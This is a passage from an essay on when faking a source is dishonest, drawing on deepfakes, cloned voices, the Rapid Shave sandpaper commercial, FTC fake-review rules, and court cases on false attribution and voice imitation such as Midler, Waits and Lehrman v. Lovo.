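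Photo illustrations are harmless when nobody could take them for records. A well-known video puts Steve Buscemi's face on Jennifer Lawrence's body, and Flattery and Miller see nothing dishonest in it. Realistic illustrations are riskier. Crippen recounts that people objected when National Geographic edited a photograph of the Giza pyramids to fit its cover in 1982, though Klenze had done much the same to Agrigento in paint. In 2020 Fox News made protests in Seattle look more ominous than they were by combining photographs, and later apologised. Even if every part of such a picture comes from a camera, viewers wrongly think that a camera recorded the whole scene.

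Sharpened pictures are harder to judge. Suppose a security camera films a car leaving a robbery, but the number plate is a blur. Brightening the image changes it by a fixed rule, so the result still depends on the car. An AI sharpening program, however, may add letters the camera never captured, based on what plates usually look like. The test is whether the letters would have been different if the plate had been. If two plates would have left the same blur, the program can't tell them apart, and its letters are a guess. The guess may be correct, but the police would still mislead people by publishing it as something the camera recorded.

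Francesco Pierini, as summarised by Cavedon-Taylor, holds that the unaltered parts of a partly altered picture are correct if they match what was in front of the camera, while the altered parts are correct if they match what the maker intended. The second test doesn't quite fit the number plate, because nobody intended those particular letters. But it still makes sense to judge the parts separately, since the police could honestly offer the outline of the car as camera evidence, but not the plate. If they published the original frame next to the sharpened one, viewers could see what the program had added.

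A recording depends on the event it presents, whether or not AI helped make it. Habgood-Coote defines "deepfake" so broadly that it includes an ordinary photograph from a camera whose autofocus relies on deep learning, yet that camera still records the scene. A remixed tape of Anthony Bourdain also depends on what he said into the microphone. The synthetic lines in *Roadrunner* depend on his writing and on other recordings, but not on any occasion when he read those words aloud.

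A cloned voice can also read its owner's own words with permission. For example, a novelist might let her publisher use a copy of her voice for an audiobook. She stands behind every word, so listeners, unlike readers of a forged letter, have someone who will answer for the content. But if the publisher advertises the audiobook as "read by the author," listeners will also believe that she decided where to pause and what to stress. Flattery similarly argues in *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes*, on the Blog of the APA, that the consent of the person depicted often isn't enough to make a fake honest.

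### The people who make, publish and share a fake

Flattery and Miller count an action as dishonest if someone intentionally misrepresents what she takes to be the facts, in a setting where she thinks many people expect facts. This covers lying, misleading and "bullshitting," which means trying to get people to do something without caring whether the claims used are true. Flattery and Miller would therefore probably call the producer who chose a synthetic voice for its low price dishonest, although definitions of deception that require intent don't cover him.

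They assess the making, distribution and viewing of a fake separately, because each stage may involve different people who know different things. Suppose a bridge collapses at night and nobody films it. An illustrator reads the engineers' report and generates a realistic picture that matches it, including a firefighter who really was there. She tells the editor of a news site how she made the picture, and he agrees to label it. He then publishes it without the label, under the caption "The bridge minutes after the collapse."

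| Person | Stage | Dishonest? |
|---|---|---|
| The illustrator | Making | No, if she made the picture for use with a clear label |
| The editor | Distribution | Yes, about whether a camera recorded the scene, but not about the collapse |
| A reader who believes the picture and shares it | Distribution | No, because she is passing on what she believes |
| A reader who realises that it is generated and shares it without saying so | Distribution | Yes, whether he wants to fool people or just doesn't care |
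| The firefighter | None | No, because he knows nothing about the picture |
| Readers who only look at it | Viewing | No |

The editor might argue that nothing else would have made readers care about the bridge. Flattery and Miller consider a similar defence of a 2019 malaria campaign in which David Beckham appeared to speak nine languages, although he had recorded his part only in English. They accept that the charity was honest about malaria. It was still dishonest about what Beckham had said and could say, and subtitles would have conveyed the message. This fits Lynch's view that deception is always about some particular matter.

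Some of Flattery and Miller's verdicts seem too strict. In 2018 a speech technology company used recordings of John F. Kennedy to produce audio of the speech he was on his way to give when he was assassinated. Flattery and Miller call this partly dishonest because the company knew he never gave the speech. But the speech is famous because he never gave it, so if the company presented the audio as a lost speech brought to life, most listeners would have understood it was a reconstruction, and it is hard to see what the company misrepresented. The verdict would be right for someone who posted the same audio as a newly discovered rehearsal tape.

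The illustrator's position is less clear if she suspects that the editor will drop the label. In a footnote, Flattery and Miller discuss a man who truthfully tells a friend about a fish he caught, knowing that the friend exaggerates and will probably spread a distorted version. They say he isn't dishonest, because the people who hear the friend's version aren't his intended audience. The illustrator could say the same about the site's readers, since she told the editor the truth. But the readers will see the actual picture she made for publication, and the Blog of the APA gives a revised definition that covers anyone a person reasonably foresees will be in her audience. By that definition, she is probably dishonest if she hands over the picture expecting the editor to publish it unlabelled. That seems the better answer, because she could have put the label inside the picture, so that he would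 have had to remove it deliberately.

Flattery and Miller think a person who distributes a labeled fake is probably honest if she adds the label to prevent deception and believes it will work. The label alone isn't enough for them, so an editor who labels the bridge picture only because his lawyer insists, and hopes readers won't notice the label, fails this test even if every reader notices it. This is a reasonable judgment about the editor, but a reader mainly needs to know whether the label works, which doesn't depend on his motives.

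They also accept that passing off a generated picture would rarely be dishonest if most people stopped assuming that realistic pictures were photographs, though they doubt this will happen soon. The editor could then hardly mislead anyone about the bridge picture, but he would also have trouble convincing anyone that a genuine photograph he later obtained of the collapse was real.

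## When a false source is serious enough to count as deception

If faking a source is deception even when the content is true, a rule against it seems to forbid many things that few people want to ban. Mary Ann Evans published her novels as George Eliot, politicians read out speeches their aides wrote, actors drink cold tea and call it whisky, and the narrators of novels remember things that never happened. The philosophers' definitions can't separate these cases from a forged doctor's signature, because none of the definitions requires the false belief to matter.

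American advertising law has had to draw that line. It forbids only deception that is *material*, meaning likely to affect what the audience decides. In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a false source can be material when the claim it supports is true. (The FTC is the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices advertising.)

### Sandpaper made of plexiglass

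The FTC's *In the Matter of Colgate-Palmolive Company et al* (1961) describes three one-minute television commercials that Colgate-Palmolive ran in 1959 for its shaving cream, Rapid Shave. In the first, the football player Frank Gifford takes off a sandpaper mask to show heavy stubble. The announcer promises to prove the cream's moisturizing power. A hand spreads the cream on what looks like coarse sandpaper, and a razor immediately scrapes a clean path through it. The announcer says, "It was apply . . . soak . . . and off in a stroke," pausing for no more than a second on either side of "soak." The screen then splits to show Gifford shaving on one side and the sandpaper on the other.

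The "sandpaper" was a sheet of plexiglass with sand on it. Colgate and its advertising agency, Ted Bates, explained that real sandpaper looks like plain coloured paper on television. That was true, but real sandpaper of this kind had to soak for about 80 minutes before anyone could shave it. The FTC found two deceptions. The commercials exaggerated what the cream could do, and they made viewers think they had watched it shave sandpaper. In the FTC's view, the second deception would have remained even if Rapid Shave had worked as shown.

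Colgate and Bates appealed to the First Circuit, a federal court one level below the Supreme Court. *Colgate-Palmolive Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1962) upheld the finding about the cream but not the one about the prop. During the hearing, the judges asked the FTC's lawyer to imagine a celebrity who truthfully says he loves a certain iced tea while drinking coloured water, because real tea loses its colour on camera. The lawyer said this would be deceptive too, defending in court the sweeping rule that critics fear.

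The judges threw out the FTC's order, and the FTC wrote a narrower one that covered only undisclosed props in a "test, experiment or demonstration" that an advertiser presents as actual proof. The First Circuit rejected that as well, and the FTC went to the Supreme Court. By then nobody disputed that the commercials had misrepresented the soaking time, but the Supreme Court assumed that the product claim was true so that it could rule on the prop alone.

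### The claim that viewers were seeing for themselves

Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for the majority, accepted the FTC's finding that the commercials made three claims.

1. Rapid Shave can shave sandpaper.
2. Somebody has done an experiment that confirms this.
3. The viewer is now seeing that experiment for himself.

The third is a source claim, and it was false no matter how well the cream worked. Colgate denied making it, since nobody in the commercials says "this is real sandpaper," but Warren thought the FTC could reasonably infer it from what viewers saw and heard.

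Colgate and Bates also argued that only facts about the product can be material, because buyers want to know whether the cream works and don't care how a commercial shows it. This is an advertiser's version of the view that honesty concerns only what a speaker conveys about the world. Warren answered with earlier cases, under which a seller may not advertise a fake discount, even if the goods are worth what the customer pays, or sell reprocessed goods as new, even if they are just as good. The customer's preference for new goods may be irrational, but the seller isn't allowed to overcome it with a falsehood.

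The opinion's closest comparison is to false testimonials and certifications. Suppose a seller has tested his product and knows it works, but falsely announces that a respected expert or a laboratory has confirmed it. He has told the public that it can "rely on something other than his word." Warren thought it made no difference whether that something was a celebrity, a testing agency or the viewer's own eyes.

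Colgate compared its use of plexiglass to copying a celebrity's real written endorsement onto another material because the original paper wouldn't show up on camera. It argued that both were harmless. Warren agreed that copying the endorsement would be harmless, but not that the cases were alike. Viewers shown the copy would still have the celebrity's word, whereas the commercials led viewers to believe they were seeing an experiment when they weren't.

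### Mashed potato and ice cream

Ice cream melts under studio lights, so an advertiser might film mashed potato instead. In *Colgate-Palmolive Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1963), its second ruling in the case, the First Circuit found "no substantial logical difference" between this and Colgate's use of plexiglass in place of sandpaper. The judges reasoned that if Colgate implied "this is real sandpaper," then the ice cream company implies "this is our ice cream."

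Warren replied that the actors happily eating the potato in the commercial only illustrate the company's claim that its ice cream is good, and that the company isn't offering the potato as extra proof. But if the company asked viewers to see the rich texture and full colour for themselves, perhaps next to a rival's product, the potato would be false proof, like the plexiglass. The FTC had made the same distinction in 1961 about red wine standing in for coffee. A steaming cup in the background is harmless, but a close-up is deceptive if the announcer says that the coffee's dark colour proves its quality, because viewers would be checking the claim against wine.

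In both examples the prop stays the same and only the advertiser's use of it changes. That answers the First Circuit's point about logic, although it leaves some borderline cases. The judges asked about a commercial in which a child smiles after taking medicine. Viewers know that an adult would be acting, but they might take a small child's smile as a real reaction to the taste. There is no exact age at which this changes, but the uncertainty is about how viewers understand the smile. If they take it as evidence of the taste, faking it is deceptive.

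The FTC suggested checking whether a false source helps to persuade people by imagining that they are told the truth. If viewers knew that the razor was scraping plexiglass, the sandpaper test would no longer impress them. This check is useful but needs some care, because telling viewers about the mashed potato might also put them off, simply by spoiling their appetite. Their reaction shows that they were relying on the source only if the truth removes a reason to believe what the commercial claimed, as it would for Rapid Shave's viewers.

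### Harlan's dissent

Justice John Marshall Harlan, joined by Justice Potter Stewart, thought Warren should have focused on what viewers saw on the screen rather than what happened in the studio. If the image matched what real sandpaper would look like in front of them, Harlan found no misrepresentation that should matter legally. Anyone who doubted the commercial could buy a can of Rapid Shave and some sandpaper and get the same result.

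He added that footage of real materials can still mislead viewers. On the television of the time, a white towel looked dingy grey and a blue one looked sparkling white. Colgate could wash a white sheet in a rival's detergent, film it without any tricks, and make the rival's product look useless. A rule that required real materials would allow this but forbid a prop that corrected the distortion.

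The detergent example shows that using real materials isn't enough, but not that an accurate picture is. Harlan's test works only for someone who already knows the true result. The judges could use it because they had assumed that result, but the viewers didn't know it and were invited to find out by watching the commercial.

The facts that the Court set aside also show how little viewers could learn from the plexiglass. Real sandpaper needed about 80 minutes, while the plexiglass came clean in seconds. The prop would have looked just as impressive if the claim were false, much as a generated picture of a bridge can show sound bolts whatever state the real ones are in. Even if the cream had worked, viewers who relied on the demonstration would have been right by luck.

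Harlan could have replied, as the First Circuit pointed out, that viewers of a genuine test also depend on the advertiser. Commercials are normally recorded in advance, so viewers have to trust that they aren't watching the one success in fifty attempts. This makes a filmed test weaker evidence, but one real success would still have shown that a razor can shave sandpaper seconds after someone applies the cream, which Colgate could not do.

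He also thought that the copied endorsement was just like the sandpaper test, because in both cases the real proof exists off screen. (The Court was assuming that Colgate had done its own successful experiment.) But a celebrity can tell the public if she never wrote the letter. Only Colgate could vouch for its experiment, so a viewer who learned about the prop would again have to take the seller's word.

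The one real hardship left from Harlan's dissent is that of an advertiser whose product works but doesn't look right on camera. Warren, writing for the majority, was confident that the "ingenious advertising world" could find a way to tell viewers the truth, and if it couldn't, the commercial would have to be dropped. A caption explaining that the demonstration was simulated would have taken a few seconds and made the commercial less dramatic. That seems fair, since the drama came from viewers' belief that the test was real.

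### Invented customers

The FTC now applies much the same principle to online reviews. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect in October of that year. Among other things, it forbids a business to write, create or sell a review or testimonial that materially misrepresents any of three facts:

- that the reviewer exists
- that the reviewer used the product or had some other experience with it
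- what that experience was like

Nothing in this list depends on whether the product is good. A company that makes an excellent bicycle helmet and invents a satisfied customer breaks the rule, even if every word about the helmet is true. The rule also covers some real people with sincere opinions. A manager at the company who loves the helmet has to disclose her job when she reviews it, because shoppers would otherwise think she was an independent customer.

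JD Supra reported that the FTC, when it issued the rule, said it wanted to "deter AI-generated fake reviews." The three facts cover such reviews without mentioning AI, because they concern whether a real customer had the experience described, regardless of who chose the words. If a company gets a language model to write as 200 delighted customers, it falsely claims that those customers exist. If a real customer asks a chatbot to tidy up her account of a helmet she really wore, none of the three facts is false.

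Enforcement began slowly. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies. In its *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), the FTC threatens penalties of up to $53,088 for each violation. By then, according to DLA Piper (2025), the FTC had alleged a breach of the rule in only one case, against the company Growth Cave. Its testimonials allegedly came from people who hid that they worked for it.

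Two larger cases followed in 2026. In April the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements meant to make children taller, of publishing several thousand five-star customer reviews written by its own employees. It also alleged that automated accounts posing as real people had posted software-generated comments on the company's Facebook and Instagram pages. According to the FTC, TruHeight and its two principals settled for $750,000, and the final order bars them from using fake reviews. In May the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes the complaint, which alleges that the company invented local repair firms, wrote and bought praise for them, and attached photographs of real people, who also have reason to complain.

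The FTC also accused all three companies of misleading customers about what they were selling. Growth Cave allegedly exaggerated how much its customers would earn, TruHeight made health claims without good evidence, and Premium Home Service employed no technicians. The rule clearly covers an invented customer who tells the truth, but these cases don't show how eager the FTC would be to pursue a company for that alone. The Rapid Shave case also began with a false product claim. Regulators may rarely see true content from a false source, because a business with a good product can usually find real customers to praise it.

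The FTC has been less consistent about companies that only supply the tools. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, which sold an AI writing service that could produce reviews. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order* (2025) explains that Rytr had posted no reviews itself, but the FTC argued that it had given others the means to deceive. The FTC had used the same argument in 1961 against Ted Bates, which devised the sandpaper test and then claimed to be merely Colgate's agent. Rytr agreed to stop offering the service, but the FTC cancelled the agreement on the same day as the warning letters. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the FTC concluded that the alleged facts did not break the law and that the order burdened AI innovation without helping consumers.

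The legal conclusion is easier to defend than the talk of innovation. The user tells shoppers that a customer exists only when he posts the draft review on his screen, and he may be a real customer. Bates, by contrast, designed a particular false demonstration and put it on national television. A tool that offered to post its drafts under 200 invented names would look much more like Bates.

### A four-part test

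Together, these cases suggest when a false source is serious enough for an honesty rule to forbid it. Four conditions have to hold.

1. The message conveys a source claim to its audience.
2. The source claim is false.
3. The speaker invites the audience to rely on the source claim, by offering it as a reason to believe or do something.
4. The audience has not agreed to the pretence.

The third condition comes from the contrast between the plexiglass and the mashed potato. The fourth is only implicit in *Colgate-Palmolive*, where the FTC's order covered undisclosed props, but it is needed to account for games and fiction. None of the conditions requires intent. The FTC likewise treated it as settled in 1961 that it did not have to prove intent to deceive. The test can therefore apply even to a producer who chose a synthetic voice only because it was cheap.

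| Case | Source claim | Is it false? | Does the speaker invite reliance on it? | Has the audience agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist's pen name | A person of this name wrote the book | Yes | No | Partly, since readers know that some authors use pen names |
| A minister's speech, written by an aide | The minister stands behind these words | No | Yes | No pretence to agree to |
| A medical article, written by a drug company and signed by a professor | The professor did the work and judged the evidence | Yes | Yes | No |
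| A poker bluff with a faked tremble | The player's hand is shaking from nerves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A novel with a first-person narrator | The narrator saw these events | Yes | Only within the story | Yes |

Only the medical article meets all four conditions, but small changes to the other cases would alter the result.

A pen name is harmless when readers can judge the book without it. Readers of *Middlemarch*, for example, don't have to trust a man called George Eliot. But if a publisher puts an invented "Dr. Helen Marsh" on the cover of a diet book, readers have a false reason to follow the diet, even if the diet is sound. A novel can have the same problem if its jacket falsely says the author fought in the war it describes, because readers may trust its details of army life for that reason. The same distinction applies to a chatbot's invented name, which may be just a label or may come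 with false nursing qualifications.

The minister's listeners care most about whether she will answer for what she says, and she will. Most of them also know that ministers have speechwriters. She would go too far if she said she had sat up all night writing the speech, or if she told a moving story her aide had invented about her meeting a patient in a hospital corridor. The second would be Mike Daisey's offence. Some speeches do imply that the speaker wrote them. A bridegroom who buys his wedding speech lets his guests take the words as a sign of how well he knows his bride, and most of them would feel differently about the speech if they knew he had bought it.

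The professor might say that he is no different from the minister, because he has read the article, agrees with it and will answer for it. But a doctor who reads a medical journal also wants to know that whoever chose which results to emphasise had no stake in selling the drug. His name leads her to believe that an independent expert made that choice, when in fact the company did. Even if every figure in the article is correct, she will give it too much weight, just as shoppers do with five reviews by one author. If a clear note said that the company wrote the first draft, the source claim would be true and there would be nothing to forbid.

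An ordinary poker bluff misrepresents content, namely the player's cards. The faked tremble adds a false source, because it presents a deliberate signal as an involuntary one. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues discuss an account on which bluffing breaks the norms of assertion but follows those of the game. Other players can trust a bluffer to play by the rules, but they couldn't trust someone who had stacked the deck. So players at an online table have agreed that their opponents may bluff, but not that one person may secretly control three seats. Such secret control also creates a false source, and no convention of poker excuses it.

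Readers of a novel know that the narrator is invented, so his "I saw it" gives them no reason to believe that anything happened. If a publisher sells the same text as a memoir, all four conditions hold. The audience, not just the author, has to understand that the work is fiction. Daisey's appeal to the conventions of theatre fails for this reason.

Audiences can also be divided, with only some people aware of the pretence. The FTC tends to protect those who aren't, and in 1961 it described its task as protecting "the trusting as well as the suspicious." That standard is demanding for art, because a few people will believe almost anything. A more workable rule would depend on whether the speaker could expect a substantial number of people to be taken in, and whether he could have told them the truth without losing much.

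*Roadrunner* is harder to classify than any case in the table, because the film doesn't obviously invite viewers to rely on Anthony Bourdain's voice. His words to David Choe are genuine, and a defender could say that the synthetic voice only sets the mood, like mashed potato standing in for ice cream in a scene. That would be convincing for a line about the weather. But the line asks Choe whether he is happy, in a film about a man who later killed himself, and viewers will listen to the voice for signs of how Bourdain felt. To that extent Morgan Neville was using the voice as evidence, and because a model produced the delivery, it was no better as evidence of Bourdain's feelings than the plexiglass in the shaving cream ad was of the product's quality.

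## The wrong done to the person named as the source

Each condition in the four-part test concerns the audience. But faking a source can also wrong the person whose name, voice or face the faker uses, and that person may have a complaint even when nobody is fooled.

If an advertiser uses a clone of an actor's voice to read an entirely true script, who has grounds to complain depends on whether the actor agreed and whether listeners know the voice is cloned.

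| | Listeners know it is a clone | Listeners think it is the actor |
|---|---|---|
| The actor agreed | Nobody | The listeners |
| The actor did not agree | Often still the actor | Both |

The actor's permission doesn't correct what listeners believe, and neither does the novelist's consent to her cloned audiobook. Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey gave such permission in 2025, when they made deals that let the company ElevenLabs replicate their voices (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*).

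Telling the audience that the source is fake may not help the person imitated. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) describes the face-swapped pornography that appeared on Reddit in 2017. Users ordered videos of particular actresses performing particular sex acts, so they knew the videos were fake. They would have learned nothing new from a label, and the actresses would have had the same reason to object.

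### Alan Clark's secret diary

In Britain, section 84 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* gives people a right not to be falsely credited as the author of a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work, or as the director of a film. The attribution can be "express or implied," so a misleading heading may be enough.

The section contains no defence for accurate works. If a publisher prints a sound first-aid guide under the name of a surgeon who had nothing to do with it, she can complain just as she could about a dangerous one. The publisher can infringe her right without knowing that the attribution is false, but a bookshop that sells the guide infringes it only if it knows or has reason to believe that the attribution is false. The right covers only authorship and direction. Anthony Bourdain wrote the email to David Choe, so a film that credits him with the words probably doesn't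 infringe the right, even if a model produced the voice.

Alan Clark, a Conservative MP whose published diaries had been successful, relied on section 84 against the London *Evening Standard*. In 1997 the newspaper began a weekly parody called "Alan Clark's Secret Election Diary," with his photograph beside the heading. A short introduction gave Peter Bradshaw's name in capitals and explained that he was imagining how Clark might have recorded events. Kathy Marks, who covered the case for The Independent, thought careful readers had plenty of clues that the column was a parody, including its fantastical version of Clark's life.

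Mr Justice Lightman nevertheless ruled for Clark, as O'Hanlon (1998) explains in *Law report*. The format gave conflicting messages about who had written the columns, and a substantial number of readers would think that Clark had. The judge paid particular attention to evidence about how closely people read the newspaper, especially the introduction. The *Evening Standard* had printed the truth every week, but not prominently enough to correct the impression given by the heading and photograph.

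The truth or absurdity of the diary entries was no defence. Lightman said the parodies could continue if the newspaper made it sufficiently plain that Bradshaw was the author. Clear disclosure would have been a defence because Clark's legal complaint was that readers mistook him for the writer.

### Singers who refused to advertise

American courts have protected voices as well as authorship. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want To Dance" in a television commercial. Her manager refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backing singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. People who heard the commercial told Midler it sounded exactly like her.

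The agency had a licence to use the song, and the commercial didn't show or name Midler. It faked only the singer's identity, but Judge Noonan (1988) held in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* that sellers take something that isn't theirs when they deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. It didn't matter whether the commercial told the truth about the car, because Midler had the right to decide whether her voice was used to sell it.

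Tom Waits had an even stronger reason to object, because he had said publicly that musicians should not do commercials. In 1988 Frito-Lay advertised a new flavour of Doritos on more than 250 radio stations with a jingle modelled on "Step Right Up," Waits's parody of sales talk. The singer, Stephen Carter, had spent ten years perfecting his imitation of Waits. The advertising agency's executive producer was worried enough to record a second version with someone else, but Frito-Lay chose Carter's.

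Judge Boochever (1992), in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.*, upheld $2 million in punitive damages and $375,000 in compensation. Only $100,000 of the compensation was for the fee Waits could have charged; the rest was $200,000 for his distress and $75,000 for damage to his standing and future earning power. The judge reasoned that the commercial had made Waits look like a hypocrite. Even if the chips were as good as the jingle claimed, listeners would have falsely believed that Waits had agreed to advertise them.

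Waits also won a separate claim for false endorsement, under a federal law against misleading consumers about who approves of a product. The appeal court upheld the claim but cancelled the jury's separate $100,000 award for it, because it duplicated the other damages. Frito-Lay argued that only a competitor could bring such a claim. Boochever answered that a supposed endorser is rarely a competitor, yet is the person best placed to enforce the law. Protecting the listeners' interest in knowing who was singing therefore depended on Waits being willing to sue, and he would have had no reason to sue if he had secretly sold his permission.

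Frito-Lay might have won if its advertisement had said that the singer wasn't Waits. The trial judge had told the jury that the imitation had to make people who knew Waits's voice believe he was singing, not just remind them of him. But the same appeal court took a broader view in another 1992 case, *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc* (Goodwin, 1992). Samsung's advertisement showed a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery chosen to resemble those of Vanna White, a game-show presenter. Nobody would have mistaken the robot for her, but a jury later awarded her $403,000, according to the University of Oregon's *J385* course notes. American publicity law can therefore protect someone's identity even when the audience knows it isn't seeing that person.

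### Misquotation and missing credit

Libel law also protects people from false attribution, but only when it damages their reputation. In 1983 The New Yorker published Janet Malcolm's profile of the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson. He sued over six passages containing quotations that were not in the more than 40 hours of interviews she had taped. Malcolm replied that she had not recorded all of their conversations.

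In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), Justice Anthony Kennedy of the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a made-up quotation can injure someone in two ways. It can attribute a false fact to him, such as an invented confession to a crime. Or it can make him look bad because he seems to have said it, whether or not it is true. Kennedy's example was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a reporter had invented the remark, Lennon might have been able to sue regardless of whether it was true. Similarly, the journalist Janet Malcolm quoted Masson predicting that other analysts would call him the greatest analyst "who ever lived" after Freud, and the Court could see that this might harm him without deciding how great an analyst he was.

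But as a public figure, Masson also had to prove that Malcolm had published a falsehood knowingly or recklessly. The Court held that deliberately changing someone's words doesn't count as knowing falsehood unless it materially changes the meaning. Masson had said on tape that he "just liked" the name Moussaieff, and Malcolm quoted him as saying "it sounded better." The Court thought this change made no real difference. Malcolm also quoted him as saying that two senior colleagues treated him like an "intellectual gigolo." On tape he said only that he was too junior for important analysts "to be caught dead with" him. The Court let a jury consider that passage and four others. Masson eventually lost. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* reports that a second jury found some of the quotations false and one defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that libel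 requires.

Justice Byron White disagreed about the harmless changes. He argued that quotation marks mean a person spoke those words, so a reporter who knows the person didn't say them is publishing a known falsehood. A reporter who can't remember the exact words can leave out the quotation marks. White seems right about what quotation marks mean to readers. The majority's rule still makes sense for libel, because a misquotation that leaves someone's meaning intact doesn't damage their reputation, but that doesn't make the misquotation honest.

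The majority also counted any meaning that comes from "the manner or fact of expression." That matters for synthetic voices because a clone could read a man's exact words in a bitter tone he never used, and so change his meaning more than a reporter would by tidying up his grammar.

*Dastar* set a different kind of limit. General Dwight Eisenhower's war memoir became a television series, whose copyright expired in 1977. In 1995 Dastar copied the series, cut it to just over half its length, removed the references to the book and sold it as its own production, with its employees credited as the producers. Twentieth Century Fox sued under the same federal law that Waits had used, which forbids false claims about the "origin" of goods.

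Justice Scalia (2003), in *Dastar Corp. v. Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp*, held that the origin of a videotape is whoever makes the tape, not the author of the ideas or film on it. He reasoned that people who buy a cola don't usually care who invented the recipe. He recognised that book and video buyers might well care who created the work, but thought that a right to credit here would conflict with copyright law, which lets anyone copy a work without credit once its copyright has expired. He also declined to send sellers on a "search for the source of the Nile and all its tributaries" to work out whom to credit. Fox hadn't made most of the Eisenhower series in the case itself, and the footage came from the armed forces, newsreel cameramen and others.

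Dastar won because the word "origin" didn't cover the kind of source it had concealed, not because the footage was genuine. The Nile argument is a good reason not to make everyone credit every contributor, and anyone writing honesty rules for AI systems, which learn from millions of authors, should take it seriously. It is a weaker reason for letting a company credit its own staff with other people's work. It also doesn't help an advertiser in Frito-Lay's position, who can avoid pretending to have Tom Waits without tracing any contributors.

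### Cloned voices

Advertisers can now use an AI clone of a voice instead of finding a singer who has practised imitating it for ten years. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage allege that Lovo misled them about how it would use their voices and then sold AI clones of them. The law firm Fredrikson reports that Lovo allegedly marketed the clones under pseudonyms, and that Lehrman discovered his while listening to a podcast that it partly narrated.

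In July 2025 Judge Oetken ruled on which claims in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) could go ahead, without yet deciding whether the allegations were true. He dismissed most of the trademark and copyright claims but allowed those under New York's publicity law, which forbids the commercial use of a person's voice without permission. As Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) explains, he reasoned that the law protects identity and that a voice clone is a recognisable representation of it. A consumer protection claim also survived, so the actors can argue both that Lovo used their voices without permission and that it misled its customers.

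A Tokyo court went further in September 2026 by recognising, for the first time in Japan, a right to one's own voice. Kenjiro Tsuda, an actor known for his deep voice, plays Kento Nanami in the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. An anonymous TikTok account called "Nanami" used what he said was a clone of his voice to narrate more than 180 videos about urban legends and the paranormal. The defence argued that the voice only sounded like Tsuda's and hadn't damaged his reputation. Judge Aya Takahashi compared a voice to a portrait and held that exploiting its commercial appeal without permission infringes publicity rights, Yamaguchi reports. The court dismissed Tsuda's demand to have the videos deleted, because the account had already closed. As in Midler's case, it made no difference whether the narration was true.

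Legislators have begun to write such rights into law. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects people against unauthorised use of their voices, whether recorded or simulated. In 2025 the Danish government proposed giving everyone a right against realistic digital imitations of themselves, with exceptions for parody and satire.

The version of the proposed NO FAKES Act reintroduced in the U.S. Congress in April 2025 would create a national right to control digital replicas of one's voice and likeness. A disclaimer that a replica is unauthorised would be no defence. Documentaries would be exempt unless the replica gives the false impression that the person took part in the recording. If the bill had been law, *Roadrunner* would probably have lost that exemption, because Morgan Neville wanted the synthetic lines to pass for recordings. He would then have needed permission from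 whoever controlled Bourdain's rights.

### A claim over how others present us

Most of these cases involve performers who could have charged for what someone took. A schoolteacher whose voice has no market value may have just as strong a moral complaint. De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, bases that complaint on the connection between voice, face and identity. Who we are to other people depends largely on how we look, speak and behave in front of them, and we normally have some influence over that. A realistic fake shapes their view of us without our having any say. De Ruiter concludes that people have a moral right to protection against such portrayals if they would object to them. Whether the fake deceives viewers and what its maker intended are separate considerations.

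A fake can do harm partly because its words are true. Suppose a politician privately thinks that her local hospital should close, but has decided not to say so. Someone releases a synthetic recording in which she says it. She now has to lie about her opinion or admit it, because if she says only that the recording is fake, people will ask whether she agrees with it. Rini and Cohen call this *illocutionary harm*, the harm of being wrongly forced to say something. They think it can happen even if nobody believes the fake. Waits experienced a milder version when he spent days phoning friends to tell them that he wasn't the singer in the Doritos ad.

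The faker has taken away the politician's choice about whether to say what she thinks. A newspaper that learned her opinion from a colleague might embarrass her just as much, but it would be reporting her opinion on the colleague's word, not presenting it as her own announcement.

The obvious objection is that a right to control how others present us would help people suppress criticism they dislike. Politicians object to accurate biographies, impressionists and cartoons, and a society that let them forbid these would be much worse off. Realistic imitation can also make a point that a cartoon can't. In a 2018 video that de Ruiter describes, Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump, until a split screen reveals that the actor and director Jordan Peele is supplying the words. The video warns viewers about deepfakes by briefly fooling them. American law allows such work. Noonan's opinion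 in *Midler* quotes the principle that "informative or cultural" uses of someone's identity are immune.

This objection defeats a general right of veto, but not a narrower right to stop others from passing off their words as ours. Peele made Obama appear to say things he hadn't said, then revealed that the words were his own, so viewers who watched to the end knew who was speaking. Lightman applied a similar test in Clark's case when he asked whether the columns had misled readers "more than momentarily." This test restricts satirists somewhat, because a spoof diary is funnier if the reader half believes it, and a prominent disclaimer spoils part of the joke. Still, Bradshaw could keep his jokes about Clark as long as readers knew that Bradshaw had written them.

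The narrower right doesn't protect the actresses on Reddit, because nobody thought they had taken part. Their complaint depends on de Ruiter's broader claim that using someone's realistic image against her will can be wrong in itself. That claim is most convincing when the image is used sexually or to sell something without paying the person, and the case for free expression is weak in both situations. It is least convincing for jokes about how a minister does her job, but a sexual video of that minister isn't criticism of her policies, even if its maker calls it a parody.

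## Disclosure rules for synthetic media

A generated photograph of a flooded street may not copy anyone's face, so perhaps nobody has a right to sue over it. Its viewers are the people misled, and lawmakers in the European Union, California and China have tried to protect them by requiring marks or labels on synthetic media. But a label can serve two purposes that conflict when the content is true.

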